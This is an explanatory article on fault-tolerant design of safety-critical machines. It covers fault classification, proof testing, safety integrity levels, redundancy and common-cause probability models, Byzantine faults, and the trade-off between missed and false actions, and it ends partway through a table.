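# Fault-tolerant design and the remaining probability of wrong decisions in safety-critical and autonomous machines

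## What it means for a machine to work when needed

Fault-tolerant design is the branch of engineering that aims to keep a machine working correctly even when some of its parts, or some of the thinking behind it, turn out to be defective. It matters most where a breakdown can kill people, as in aircraft controls, railway braking, spacecraft and chemical plants. Many of the machines concerned are protective systems. They do nothing visible for months or years and must then act correctly, sometimes within seconds. Engineers can make such a system very dependable, but they cannot bring the chance of a wrong decision down to zero, and a good part of the field consists of working out how large the remaining chance is and how anybody could know. ("Decision" here means only the machine's output: it acts or it does not.)

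An emergency shutdown system in a chemical plant illustrates most of the ideas. A vessel holds a reacting mixture under pressure. The plant's ordinary controls keep the pressure in its normal range, and the separate shutdown system closes the feed valve if the pressure rises past a set limit. Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, divides any system of this type into sensors, a "logic solver" (usually one or more computers) and the parts that act physically, such as valves or brakes. All three must work, because even a perfect computer can't stop the feed if the valve is stuck. A demand occurs each time the pressure passes the limit.

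### From fault to failure

Suppose sludge blocks the narrow pipe between the vessel and the pressure sensor. The blockage is a fault, a defect that may never cause harm. The sensor now measures the pressure trapped in the pipe, say 6 bar, and the computer stores 6 while the pressure in the vessel climbs to 11. This wrong value is an error, which Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* as the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure. The valve should close at the limit of 10 bar, but it stays open. This is a failure, an event in which the system does not deliver the service required of it.

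The chain can stop at either link. As long as the vessel itself stays at 6 bar, the blocked pipe produces no wrong value and the fault is dormant. An error can also disappear before it matters, for instance when a fresh and correct reading overwrites a corrupted one. And the chain nests: the sensor's failure to deliver a true reading counts as a fault in the larger shutdown system, so the right word depends on where one draws the boundary. (Usage varies too. The Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA, certifies civil aircraft in the United States, and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) reserves "error" for a mistake by crew, mechanics or developers.)

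A system can match its written specification exactly and still fail. If the specification sets a limit of 12 bar for a vessel that can safely bear only 10, the valve will stay open at 11, as specified. Avižienis and colleagues count this as a failure because they judge the service against the system's purpose. They concede that people may recognise such a failure only afterwards, from its consequences, and may dispute it.

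The blocked pipe and the wrong limit are different kinds of fault, and the difference affects every probability in this subject. The blockage is a random hardware fault, a physical breakdown at an unpredictable time. An engineer can estimate how often it happens from the records of a few thousand similar sensors. The wrong limit is a systematic fault. It causes a failure on every demand that peaks between 10 and 12 bar, and replacing the computer with a new one of the same type does not fix it. Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documents removes it, which is close to Rausand's definition of a systematic fault.

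Hitt and Mulcare (2001), in *Fault-Tolerant Avionics*, distinguish component faults, which engineers can often predict along with the errors they cause, from design faults, which appear unexpectedly and cause unanticipated errors. Their example is a design error in the arithmetic unit of a widely used microprocessor, which could make every chip give a wrong result even if it was physically sound. They judged that the main threat in safety-critical applications was no longer physical hardware faults but failures that strike several redundant parts at once, generally from a single cause.

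A systematic fault causes failure every time its conditions occur, so the probability that it causes a failure is the probability that those conditions occur. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most of the design faults that remain in large software become active only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests, which engineers then struggle to reproduce. Such a fault may look as random as a worn relay to operators in the control room, but a count of worn relays in other plants gives no guidance about it.

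### Broken for months without anyone knowing

The plant's control valve moves all day, so operators soon notice if it sticks. The shutdown valve stays open for months, and a seized one looks exactly like a working one. The FAA calls this a latent failure, one that nothing detects or announces when it happens. Its exposure time is the time between one moment when the item is known to work and the next.

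Automatic self-tests catch some of these faults. They check voltages, temperatures or signal timing against expected values, or compare the data held in two units. Diagnostic coverage is the fraction of the dangerous failure rate due to faults that these tests detect. To find the remaining faults, technicians carry out a proof test, in which they exercise the system and repair any faults they find. In the example, they might apply a high pressure at the sensor and check that the valve closes.

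Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains in *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* that the longer a system goes untested, the more likely it is to have an undetected dangerous fault. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) therefore rises until someone finds and repairs the fault. Engineers usually quote the average PFD over the interval between tests. For example, if a valve seizes once in fifty years on average and is tested every year, each seizure stays hidden for about half a year, so the valve is out of action for half a year in fifty, or 1% of the time. If it is tested every five years, the figure is about 5%. The FAA's guidance for hidden failures that could contribute to a disaster is much stricter. One acceptable way to comply is to keep the product of failure rate and exposure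 time at or below one in a thousand, which for this valve would mean a check roughly every eighteen days.

These calculations assume that the test finds every fault, but HSE reports that it sometimes does not. Testing a canister of explosion-suppressing powder destroys it. Some components cannot undergo the usual test while the plant is running, and testing others would expose technicians to toxic material or dangerous pressure. Where either of two sensors can trigger the shutdown, a test of the whole system may pass while one of them is dead. A fault that the test cannot reveal remains through every inspection. The wrongly specified limit is one such fault, because a technician who checks the system against its documents will find that it trips at 12 bar, as specified, and pass it.

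### Two ways to be wrong

Rausand lists two main functions for a safety system: to act when a demand occurs, and not to act without one. A wrong decision can be a missed action, in which the machine does not act when it should, or a false action, in which it acts when it should not. In the plant, a missed action leaves the feed valve open while the pressure rises. A false action, which the industry calls a spurious trip, stops production for no reason.

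Industrial standards classify failures as "dangerous" or "safe", and these labels fit fairly well for a plant that can simply stop. They fit poorly for a crewed spacecraft, whose flight electronics activate parachutes and abort systems, because activating either at the wrong moment can be as bad as not activating it at all. In *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems*, a NASA guide to best practice, Hodson, Loveless and colleagues (2024) complain that designers sometimes analyse their systems only for loss of function and leave out inadvertent activation and other more dangerous behaviour that engineers have observed in practice. On a smaller scale, self-tests can also fail in both ways, by missing a real fault or raising an alarm about a healthy part.

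How bad a false action is depends largely on whether the machine has a safe state, a condition in which it can no longer cause the harm in question. A train can reach one by stopping, and the chemical plant can reach one by shutting its feed valve. Designers can fit a spring that closes the valve when power is lost, so that the most common breakdowns stop the plant instead of causing an explosion. This is fail-safe design in its everyday sense. Rausand notes that some safe states last only while something keeps controlling the equipment. For example, a mixture may go on producing heat after the feed has stopped and need cooling.

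Switching off the controls of an aircraft in flight would be disastrous, so its designers aim for "fail-operational" systems, which keep working after a breakdown. Hitt and Mulcare write that automatic landing on a civil airliner typically has to survive any single component failure, while electronic flight controls, which the aircraft needs from take-off to landing, typically have to survive two. Requirements for combat aircraft may be lower, since the crew can eject. Hitt and Mulcare also observe that losing an aircraft is usually worse than aborting a mission, with the possible exception of a mission to stop a missile carrying a nuclear weapon. An interceptor battery under attack cannot safely shut down either, because the missile would get through, but it may destroy a friendly aircraft if it fires at the wrong object.

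### What engineers do about it

Avižienis and colleagues sort the field's methods into four groups. Fault prevention keeps faults out of the system through sound design rules and disciplined development. Fault removal finds and corrects the faults that get in anyway, by testing and review before use and by repair afterwards; the proof test belongs here. Fault tolerance keeps the system delivering its service despite the faults that remain, for example with three pressure sensors and a rule that closes the valve when any two read high. Fault forecasting estimates how many faults remain, how often they will cause failures, and with what consequences.

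None of these is complete. As their authors acknowledge, faults are unavoidable, so systems are "never totally available, reliable, safe, or secure." Fault tolerance works only against the faults its designers had in mind. For example, three identical sensors guard well against one blocked pipe, but not against a wrongly specified limit. Hitt and Mulcare add that tolerating every possible fault is generally not economical, so designers choose which faults to tolerate based on their likelihood and effects. Accordingly, one definition from Avižienis and colleagues describes a dependable system as one that avoids failures more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Applying this definition requires putting a number on what is acceptable.

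### The target numbers

The most widely used scale comes from IEC 61508, a general International Electrotechnical Commission standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level corresponds to a band of average PFD for systems that act only occasionally, and to a band of dangerous failures per hour for systems in frequent or continuous use. Rausand gives the bands as follows.

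| Level | Average PFD (occasional demands) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 0.00001 to 0.000001 |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 0.000001 to 0.0000001 |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 0.0000001 to 0.00000001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 0.00000001 to 0.000000001 |

Rausand classes a system as occasional if demands come no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as proof tests. The condition makes sense because, when demands are frequent, a demand reveals the fault before a test does. The valve from the earlier example, tested yearly, is on the border between levels 1 and 2 even without counting the sensor and the computer. Even level 1 requires cutting the risk by a factor of ten or more. Wood, in *What is Good Practice for the Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems*, points out that plants also contain protective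 systems below level 1, for which there is very little guidance.

The FAA sets a stricter limit for civil aircraft. Every catastrophic failure condition (one that would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft) must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen in the whole operating life of all aircraft of that type. The corresponding probability is on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would take more than three centuries to accumulate a billion hours.

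In an appendix, the FAA traces the figure to the British certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The British authorities put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. This gave a ceiling of one per ten million flight hours for all such causes together. Analysing every hazard to show that the total stayed below the ceiling was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of one per billion flight hours. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values because it judges that the safety achieved in service has been acceptable.

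Failure limits from different industries are easy to misread side by side. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) lists several, including one failure per hundred million driving hours for road vehicles and, in Britain, less than one in ten million per year for a reactor failure that could kill more than a hundred people. The reactor limit is far stricter, even though its stated probability is ten times higher, because it covers a year (8,760 hours) rather than a single hour. The paper also gives a one-in-a-billion limit for each key component of an aircraft, whereas the FAA applies that limit to each catastrophic condition, which normally takes several component failures to bring about.

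All of these numbers are targets. A safety integrity level specifies how dependable a system has to be, given the hazard it guards against. Before a system enters service, engineers almost always have to estimate whether its design meets that target. They calculate a PFD from component failure rates, test intervals and the layout of the system (the next section gives the formulas). The estimate is only as good as its assumptions, including the assumption that proof tests find every dangerous fault. Measuring the PFD would mean counting failures against demands in real use. For a level 2 system with one demand a year, the first failure would be expected only after 100 to 1,000 years. A separate section covers the difficulty of proving such figures.

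The estimates also leave out mistakes by crew and mechanics, because the FAA does not consider it feasible at present to assign them probabilities. For design mistakes in complex systems, the FAA relies on disciplined development instead of a failure rate. It warns that a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur, and that its probability figures are not goals for accident rates.

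Rule-makers therefore do not rely on calculated probabilities alone. The FAA forbids any design in which a single failure leads to catastrophe, and asks applicants to assume that single failures will happen, however improbable they seem. In addition to a reliability figure, NASA sets a minimum number of component failures that a spacecraft must survive. Hodson and colleagues explain that this prevents designers from claiming that a part is too reliable to fail. IEC 61508 has a similar rule. If less than 60% of a complex device's random hardware failures are either safe or caught by its self-tests, the standard does not allow the device to perform a safety function without redundancy, whatever its calculated PFD.

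## Probability models of redundant systems

When one channel is not dependable enough, designers usually add a second or third. How much this helps depends on whether the channels fail independently. The oldest models assume that they do, which simplifies the arithmetic but overstates the system's reliability.

### Voting among unreliable parts

In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956, von Neumann asked how to build a dependable machine from parts that sometimes give the wrong output. His basic answer was to feed the same information to three identical machines and accept whatever output at least two of them give.

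If three machines vote and each is independently wrong with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. This is the sum of 3p²(1 − p), the probability that exactly two machines are wrong, and p³, the probability that all three are. When p is 1%, the vote is wrong about 0.03% of the time, less than one-thirtieth as often as a single machine. Voting makes no difference when p is one half, and it increases the probability of error when p is above one half.

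Without repair, a redundant system can eventually become less reliable than a single-channel one. Julitz, Tordeux and Löwer (2022), in *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems*, calculated how long various layouts of sensors and processors in a self-driving car would keep working without repair. A layout with two-out-of-three voting among both sensors and processors starts out more reliable than one sensor with one processor, but falls below it after roughly 8,000 hours at the failure rates they chose (one per 10,000 hours for a processor, one per 100,000 for a sensor). A plant that has more dependable channels, and tests and repairs them every year, stays far from that crossover.

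Von Neumann also counted the voter as an unreliable part. If the voter errs with probability ε, the system is wrong with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³), which is at least ε even if all three machines are perfect. In a long chain of steps with a vote after each, the error rate settles slightly above ε if ε is small. If ε is one sixth or more, the error rate approaches one half and the output becomes worthless.

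His proof that the method works for any machine needed a stricter limit on ε, 0.73%, and the method roughly tripled the number of parts for each further step in the calculation. A calculation 160 steps deep would have needed more parts than the supposed number of electrons in the universe. Another scheme, which needed fewer parts, replaced each wire with a bundle of wires and read a "yes" when at least 93% of them carried a signal. By his estimate, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, built from parts that err once in 200 operations, needed bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. A quarter more wires would have made the computer 1,600 times more reliable. He thought the scheme impractical with the components of his day.

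Gains that steep depend on the errors being independent. Von Neumann scrambled the order of the wires at each stage so that errors would not be correlated, and he conceded that it was "an unrealistic assumption" to treat the error probability as constant and unaffected by time, inputs or history. The voting formula also requires that working machines always agree with one another.

### From failure rate to probability of failure on demand

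Von Neumann's p is the chance of a wrong output in one operation. For a shutdown system, the corresponding number is a channel's probability of failure on demand (PFD), which grows with the time since its last proof test. Lundteigen and Rausand derive the standard results in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*. These results depend only on λ, the rate of dangerous failures that self-tests do not detect, and τ, the interval between proof tests.

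Take one complete channel of the chemical plant's shutdown system, from sensor to valve, with λ equal to 2 failures per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours). Just after a test the channel works. The chance that it has failed t hours later is very nearly λt, so it climbs in a straight line from zero to λτ, or 0.0175, just before the next test. The average over the year is half the peak:

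PFD of one channel = λτ/2 = 0.0088

This average falls in the level 2 band of IEC 61508, while the peak falls in level 1. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2010), in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, warn that a system's failure probability can meet its target on average and still exceed it late in the test interval.

Now add a second channel, and let either of them stop the feed. In this one-out-of-two design, the system misses a demand only if both channels are dead. If they fail independently, the chance of that at time t is (λt)². The average of t² over the interval is τ²/3, which gives:

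PFD of one-out-of-two = (λτ)²/3 = 0.0001

Squaring the single-channel average gives only 0.000077. The true figure is a third higher because technicians test both channels on the same day, so both are most likely to have failed at the same time. Lundteigen and Rausand derive the formula another way, which is useful for larger systems. One of the two channels fails at a combined rate of 2λ and stays failed for τ/2 on average. The other channel fails during that time at rate λ, so the plant loses both channels at a rate of 2λ × (τ/2) × λ, or λ²τ. Both then stay failed for τ/3 on average, and multiplying the rate by this duration gives (λτ)²/3 again.

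With three channels, the PFD depends on the voting rule. If any one channel can stop the feed, the system misses a demand only when all three are dead, and the PFD is (λτ)³/4, about 0.0000013. If two of the three must call for a shutdown, the system misses a demand when any two are dead. There are three possible pairs, so the PFD is three times that of the one-out-of-two design, or 0.0003. Plants still choose two-out-of-three voting because a single faulty channel then cannot cause an unnecessary shutdown (the next section covers this trade-off).

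### One cause, several dead channels

On paper, three ordinary channels tested once a year can achieve a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.0000013, almost eight times better than the lower limit of the PFD range for IEC 61508's strictest level. This figure is not credible because it assumes that the channels fail independently. If all three sensors draw their pressure through the same narrow pipe, one plug of sludge disables them together.

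Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish the root cause of such an event, here the sludge, from the coupling factor that exposes several channels to it, here the shared pipe. Other coupling factors are a shared design, software, maintenance staff, maintenance procedure or room. Engineers can reduce the cause with filters or better environmental control, and the coupling with separate pipes, separate rooms or different types of equipment.

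When analysts can identify a shared cause of failure, they can include it separately in the calculation. Rausand and Lundteigen's example for two pressure sensors has separate entries for a plugged common pipe and for miscalibration. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) describes a petroleum installation where several emergency valves closed too slowly during a fire. All of them took hydraulic power from one unit, and a recent overhaul had probably left air in its lines. A good model would include that hydraulic unit as a separate component.

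For the causes that nobody has listed, most industries use the beta factor, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a channel's failures that also disable the other channels. The model splits the failure rate into a part (1 − β)λ, which strikes each channel separately, and a part βλ, which strikes all of them together. However many channels there are, the shared part behaves like the failure of a single one and adds βλτ/2. For two channels:

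PFD of one-out-of-two = [(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2

With β at 5%, the first term is 0.00009 and the second is 0.00044, for a total of 0.00053. One failure in twenty has a shared cause, but these failures account for more than four fifths of the PFD. Adding the second channel lowers the PFD by a factor of about 17, compared with 86 if the channels failed independently.

A third channel that can also stop the feed on its own nearly eliminates the independent term but leaves the shared term unchanged. The PFD falls from 0.00053 to 0.00044, and a fourth channel would make almost no further difference. Keeping two channels and reducing β to 2%, for instance by giving each sensor its own pipe and calibration crew, would lower the PFD to about 0.00027. Testing every six months would cut the independent term to a quarter but only halve the shared term.

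### Where the value of beta comes from

The second term dominates, so the result is roughly proportional to β. Engineers often have little to base β on. Rausand and Lundteigen list three sources for estimating it: expert judgement, checklists and field data.

An early checklist, published by Humphreys in 1987, grades a plant from "a" (worst) to "e" (best) on eight matters such as separation, similarity, training and testing. Each grade carries points, and the total divided by 50,000 is β. β is 30% if all the grades are the worst and 0.1% if all are the best. All the weights come from expert judgement.

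IEC 61508 has a checklist of 37 yes-or-no questions. It leads to a β between 0.5% and 5% for the computers and between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. Rausand and Lundteigen pass on several complaints about it. Even designers find some of the questions ambiguous, for example whether all components are "conservatively rated", and the standard does not explain the scores. An improvement on one or two questions usually leaves β unchanged, so the method gives a plant little reason to make one. The checklist also gives generous credit for diversity, which some industries avoid because it complicates maintenance. As Hauge, Hoem and colleagues point out, a technician who looks after many kinds of device gets less practice on each and may introduce errors. (Whether separately written versions of software fail separately is a question for a later section.)

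In the running example, raising β from 1% to 10% increases the pair's PFD from about 0.0002 to almost 0.001. According to *SIL Calculations* (2024), guidance from an industry group called The 61508 Association, engineers typically enter the most conservative value without properly evaluating β. This is prudent if the true value lies within the checklist's range. The field study by Hauge, Hoem and colleagues suggests 11% to 20% for petroleum equipment, where an earlier handbook had 5% to 7%.

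Even with good records, the estimate of β depends on how shared failures are counted. If a plant logs 90 separate detector failures and one event that disables ten detectors at once, counting every failed detector gives 10 out of 100, or 10%. A second recognised estimator counts each shared event as two failures, however many detectors it disables, and gives 2 out of 92, or about 2%. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues consider the first approach rather conservative and the second arguably too optimistic.

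The simple beta-factor model assumes that a failure disables either one channel or all of them. Real events often disable two channels out of three, or three out of four. The model cannot represent these events, so anyone who estimates the beta factor from such data has to compromise.

### Models that allow partial failures

One alternative, which Vesely proposed in 1977, treats shared causes as random shocks to the whole group. Each shock disables each channel with a certain probability, independently of the other channels. Rausand and Lundteigen give an example with three channels, one shock per 100,000 hours and a 20% chance that a shock disables a given channel. Each shock then has a 0.8% chance of disabling all three channels and a 10.4% chance of disabling at least two. The resulting PFD is 0.00037 if any one channel can act alone and 0.0065 under two-out-of-three voting. The simple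 beta-factor model would give both designs the same shared-cause term. The drawback of the shock model is that its shock rate includes shocks that disable no channels, which hardly anyone records.

The Norwegian research institute SINTEF maintains a method called PDS, a Norwegian abbreviation for the reliability of computer-based safety systems. According to SINTEF's *Use of the PDS method for railway applications*, PDS supplements the beta factor with a configuration factor, which is 1 for a one-out-of-two system. For three channels, PDS assumes that when a shared cause has disabled two, the chance that it has also disabled the third is one half. If any channel can act alone, the system fails only when all three have failed, so the factor is 0.5. Under two-out-of-three voting, the failure of any pair is enough to disable the system, and since there are three pairs, the factor comes to 2.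 IEC 61508 contains a smaller adjustment, which multiplies β by 1.5 for two-out-of-three voting.

The table compares the results for the running example, with β at 5%.

| Design | PFD, independent channels | PFD, simple beta factor | PFD, PDS factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0088 | 0.0088 | 0.0088 |
| One-out-of-two | 0.00010 | 0.00053 | 0.00054 |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.00031 | 0.00072 | 0.00118 |
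| One-out-of-three | 0.0000013 | 0.00044 | 0.00022 |

The choice of model can decide whether a design passes. The two-out-of-three system meets level 3 (a PFD below 0.001) under the simple beta factor but misses it under PDS. In a one-out-of-three system, the third channel more than halves the PFD under PDS but cuts it by only a sixth under the beta factor. The PDS result is still about 160 times higher than it would be if the channels failed independently. PDS is more realistic because it allows partial failures, but it does so through another expert judgement, the "one half", without additional evidence.

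All of these models fit software poorly. Identical programs that receive identical inputs make identical mistakes, so β is close to 100% for a programming fault. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) adapt the beta-factor method to software in digital control systems and stress that analysts must look for software-specific attributes.

### Standby spares and self-checking pairs

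In the designs above, every channel operates all the time. A standby spare stays idle until the working unit fails and then takes over, which suits equipment that has to run continuously. A pump that cools the vessel for a year and breaks down at the same rate as before, 2 per million hours, has a chance of about 0.0175 of breaking down in that time. If the spare cannot deteriorate while idle and always takes over, the chance of losing both pumps is about (λτ)²/2, or 0.00015.

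Suppose instead that the takeover fails one time in twenty, because the switch sticks or the spare has seized unnoticed. The probability that the running unit breaks down and the spare fails to take over is then 0.05 × 0.0175, or about 0.0009, which raises the total probability of losing cooling to about 0.001. A beta factor of 5% has the same effect, because it also multiplies the whole single-unit probability by 0.05.

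An idle spare also helps only if the first unit's failure is detected. It would not help the shutdown channel in the running example, because the channel's 2 failures per million hours are by definition the ones that no self-test detects.

A self-checking pair is one way to get that detection. Two processors carry out the same calculation and a comparator checks the results. If they differ, the pair shuts itself off, because the mismatch doesn't show which result is right. A pair stops producing output about twice as often as a single processor would, but it rarely gives a wrong output, because that requires both processors to make the same mistake or the comparator to fail.

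Julitz and colleagues describe a design for cars with two such units. When one drops out, the other takes over the driving functions. Until someone restores the first unit, the car can still stop safely after a further fault but cannot keep driving. They rejected designs in which any single processor may act alone. These had the best survival figures, but their processors cannot check one another without additional equipment. Of the remaining designs, they favoured two-out-of-four voting among processors, which they found considerably more reliable than two-out-of-three. Car makers mostly discuss smaller arrangements, and Julitz and colleagues do not settle whether the gain in reliability justifies the cost.

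### Byzantine faults

Working computers give matching outputs only if they receive matching inputs, and one kind of fault gives them different inputs. A worn transmitter, for example, may put out a voltage halfway between the levels for 0 and 1, so that one computer reads "pressure high" and its neighbour reads "pressure normal". Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, after a 1982 paper in which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described generals besieging a city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors.

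Three computers cannot always reach agreement by comparing the values they received if one of them may be broken. Suppose unit A sends a reading to B and C. B receives "high" from A, but C reports that it received "normal". Either A is broken and sent two different values, or C is broken and is passing on a false one, and B receives the same messages in both cases. If C is broken, B must accept "high", because A is healthy and its reading should count. Since B cannot tell the cases apart, it must accept "high" in both. C received "normal" from A and a report of "high" from B, so by the same reasoning it must accept "normal". If A is the broken unit, B and C are both healthy but have accepted different values.

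A fourth unit, D, resolves the problem. A sends a value to B, C and D, which then report what they received to one another. Each takes the majority of the three values it now has. If A is broken, the three healthy units have the same three values and reach the same majority. If D is broken, B receives A's value both directly and through C, so A's value still has a two-to-one majority over D's false report.

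In general, tolerating f Byzantine faults requires at least 3f + 1 units. If 3f units were enough, three computers could each simulate f of them and together tolerate one broken computer, which the argument above rules out. Tolerating two such faults therefore requires seven units, whereas five are enough for a majority vote in which a working voter sees one fixed output from each unit. The bound applies to unsigned messages that arrive within a known time. If each unit can attach a signature that others cannot forge, C can no longer misreport what A sent, and three units can tolerate one broken unit.

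A triple-redundant system can thus survive one unit going completely silent and still fail if that unit keeps running but malfunctions. The beta factor does not cover this case because only one unit has failed. This report discusses recorded examples alongside the operating records.

### What the formulas leave out

The formulas so far assume perfect proof tests. Suppose the yearly test in the running example finds 90% of the dangerous failures and the rest stay hidden until a complete overhaul after ten years. The PFD of one channel then rises from 0.0088 to about 0.017. The shared term for two channels also doubles, to about 0.0008.

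The 61508 Association shows the same effect in a full system with three pressure sensors, a redundant computer and two valves. With perfect tests, the system reduces risk by a factor of 717 (one divided by its PFD). With tests that find 90% of the dangerous failures in the sensors, 98% in the computer and 85% in the valves, it reduces risk by a factor of 295. The 15% of dangerous valve failures that the tests miss are internal leaks, which a technician will not find by only watching the valve close.

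Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues assign a separate probability to failures that routine tests cannot reveal. They add it to the probability of failure on demand (PFD), and it does not depend on how often the plant runs tests. In one of their examples, technicians test a gas detector by feeding gas in through a special port, so the test misses a blockage in the main port. In another, a valve closes in every test but lacks the force to close against the pressure of a real emergency.

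Hardware failures in the voter matter less than von Neumann's result might suggest. In the Association's example with perfect tests, the computer that does the voting contributes less than 0.2% of the PFD, and the two valves contribute about three quarters. The computer's share includes only physical breakdowns, not mistakes in the voting software.

These models omit wrong specifications altogether. IEC 61508 requires a calculated probability only for random hardware faults and relies on good practice to guard against systematic ones. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues object that systematic faults can account for most of the total, and that manufacturers who exclude them sometimes claim failure rates at least ten times lower than those seen in operation. The boundary between the two types is also uncertain. Their handbook classes a plugged sensing line as systematic because the sensor itself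 still works, so whether the calculation includes the sludge in the plant's pipe may depend on who does it.

With the wrong limit from the plant example, the system misses every demand that peaks between 10 and 12 bar, however many channels it has. If one demand in a hundred peaks in that range, the true PFD is above 0.01, about twenty times the 0.00053 that the formula gives for two channels. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues would include an estimate for such faults, though they accept that the rates are hard to predict and vary between applications. For the wrong limit, the estimate would have to come from experience with other systems, because an analyst who knew enough about the plant to calculate the one-in-a-hundred figure would already have corrected the limit.

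## The trade-off between failing to act and acting wrongly

A safety system can make wrong decisions even when all its parts work and its specification is right, because its sensors supply only evidence of a demand. Detection is easy for the pressure sensor in the chemical plant, since high pressure is itself the hazard. A flame detector on the same site has to infer a fire from light, and other sources produce similar light. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, mention reflected sunlight mistaken for a fire, and welding flames, which are real but require no action. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues class a sensor's inability to distinguish true demands from false ones as a design failure. A better design can reduce these errors, but the detector will still be unable to distinguish some faint fires from some bright reflections.

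### Overlapping evidence

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s, describes decisions of this type. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* explains that the theory reduces all the evidence on one occasion to a single number. The number is higher on average when a real demand is present, but it varies between occasions, so the ranges with and without a demand overlap. The system acts whenever the number exceeds a threshold. If the threshold lies inside the overlap, some real demands fall below it (missed actions) and some harmless occasions rise above it (false actions).

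The standard version of signal detection theory assumes that the sensor's reading follows a bell curve of the same width for real demands and harmless occasions. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d prime") and measures how well the sensor separates the two. Suppose a channel misses 1 in 100 real demands and acts falsely on 1 in 1,000 harmless occasions. Its threshold must lie 3.09 standard deviations above the harmless average and 2.33 below the average for real demands, so its d′ is 5.42. Lowering the threshold on the same sensor would reduce missed demands but increase false actions.

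| Threshold (standard deviations above the harmless average) | Missed actions | False actions |
|---|---|---|
| 3.09 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2.71 | 0.34% | 0.34% |
| 2.33 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1.70 | 0.01% | 4.5% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of real demands caught against the share of harmless occasions that trigger action. The value of d′ determines the curve, and the threshold determines the point on it. As long as d′ stays the same, reducing one error increases the other. *Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles* (Kuchar, 1997) plots a similar curve for collision warnings, with unnecessary alerts against collisions. Its calculation includes the vehicle's motion and the human response as well as the sensor.

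### Where to set the threshold

The best threshold depends on what each error costs and how often real demands occur. For any sensor reading, the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that reading is in a real demand than on a harmless occasion. Landy derives the rule that minimises the average loss. If correct decisions cost nothing, the system should act when:

likelihood ratio > (harmless occasions ÷ real demands) × (cost of a false action ÷ cost of a missed action)

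Suppose there are 10,000 harmless occasions for every real demand. If a missed action is 10,000 times as bad as a false one, the right-hand side is 1 and the best threshold for the channel above is 2.71, midway between the two averages. If it is only 500 times as bad, the best threshold rises to 3.26, where the channel misses 1.6% of real demands and acts falsely on 0.06% of harmless occasions. Every threshold implies such a ratio, even if nobody chose one, and the original setting of 3.09 is best when the ratio is about 1,300.

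The harm an error would cause and the frequency of the event often favor different thresholds. An airport baggage screener has reason to set a low threshold because missing a bomb would be so harmful, but a high one because bombs are rare. Landy reports that when errors differ greatly in harm or events differ greatly in frequency, people typically move their threshold in the right direction but not far enough.

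In *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ulvila and Gaffney (2003) analyzed a 1998 test that simulated a day's traffic on an Air Force base's network, with 43 attempted intrusions in 660,000 sessions. They assumed that ignoring an intrusion is 500 times as bad as responding to a false alarm. On that assumption, the best setting of one detector caught 72% of intrusions and raised a false alarm in 0.015% of other sessions, or about 12 missed intrusions and 100 false alarms in the day. It would be best to ignore every alarm if fewer than about one session in 15 million were an intrusion, and to treat every session as an intrusion if more than 0.7% were.

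For many protective systems, nobody knows the frequency of real demands to within a factor of ten. A tenfold error in the estimate moves the best threshold by 0.43 standard deviations for a sensor with a d′ of 5.42, and by 1.15 for one with a d′ of 2, so a weaker sensor's decisions depend more on the estimated frequency.

Costs can be just as hard to agree on, and some industries set a limit for each error instead. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) states that IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard, requires a maximum rate of false trips for every safety function, but that engineers often neglect this limit in favour of the target for missed actions. Nuclear weapon designers call their own two requirements "always" and "never".

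### How voting changes both errors

Ye describes a pipeline with two shutdown valves in series. Like any one-out-of-two design, the pair rarely misses a demand. But a false closure of either valve also stops the flow, so both must stay open to avoid a false shutdown. In general, a system that acts when M of its N channels signal avoids a false action only if at least N − M + 1 channels do not signal falsely. Two-out-of-four voting, for instance, can tolerate two channels that fail to respond but only one that signals falsely.

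The table applies this to channels with the error rates used above, a 0.01 chance of missing a real demand and a 0.001 chance of acting on a harmless occasion. The two middle columns assume that the channels err independently. The last two assume that one tenth of each channel's errors come from a cause that makes all the channels err at once.

| Design | Missed, independent | False, independent | Missed, one tenth shared | False, one tenth shared |
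|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| One-out-of-two | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.0011 | 0.0019 |
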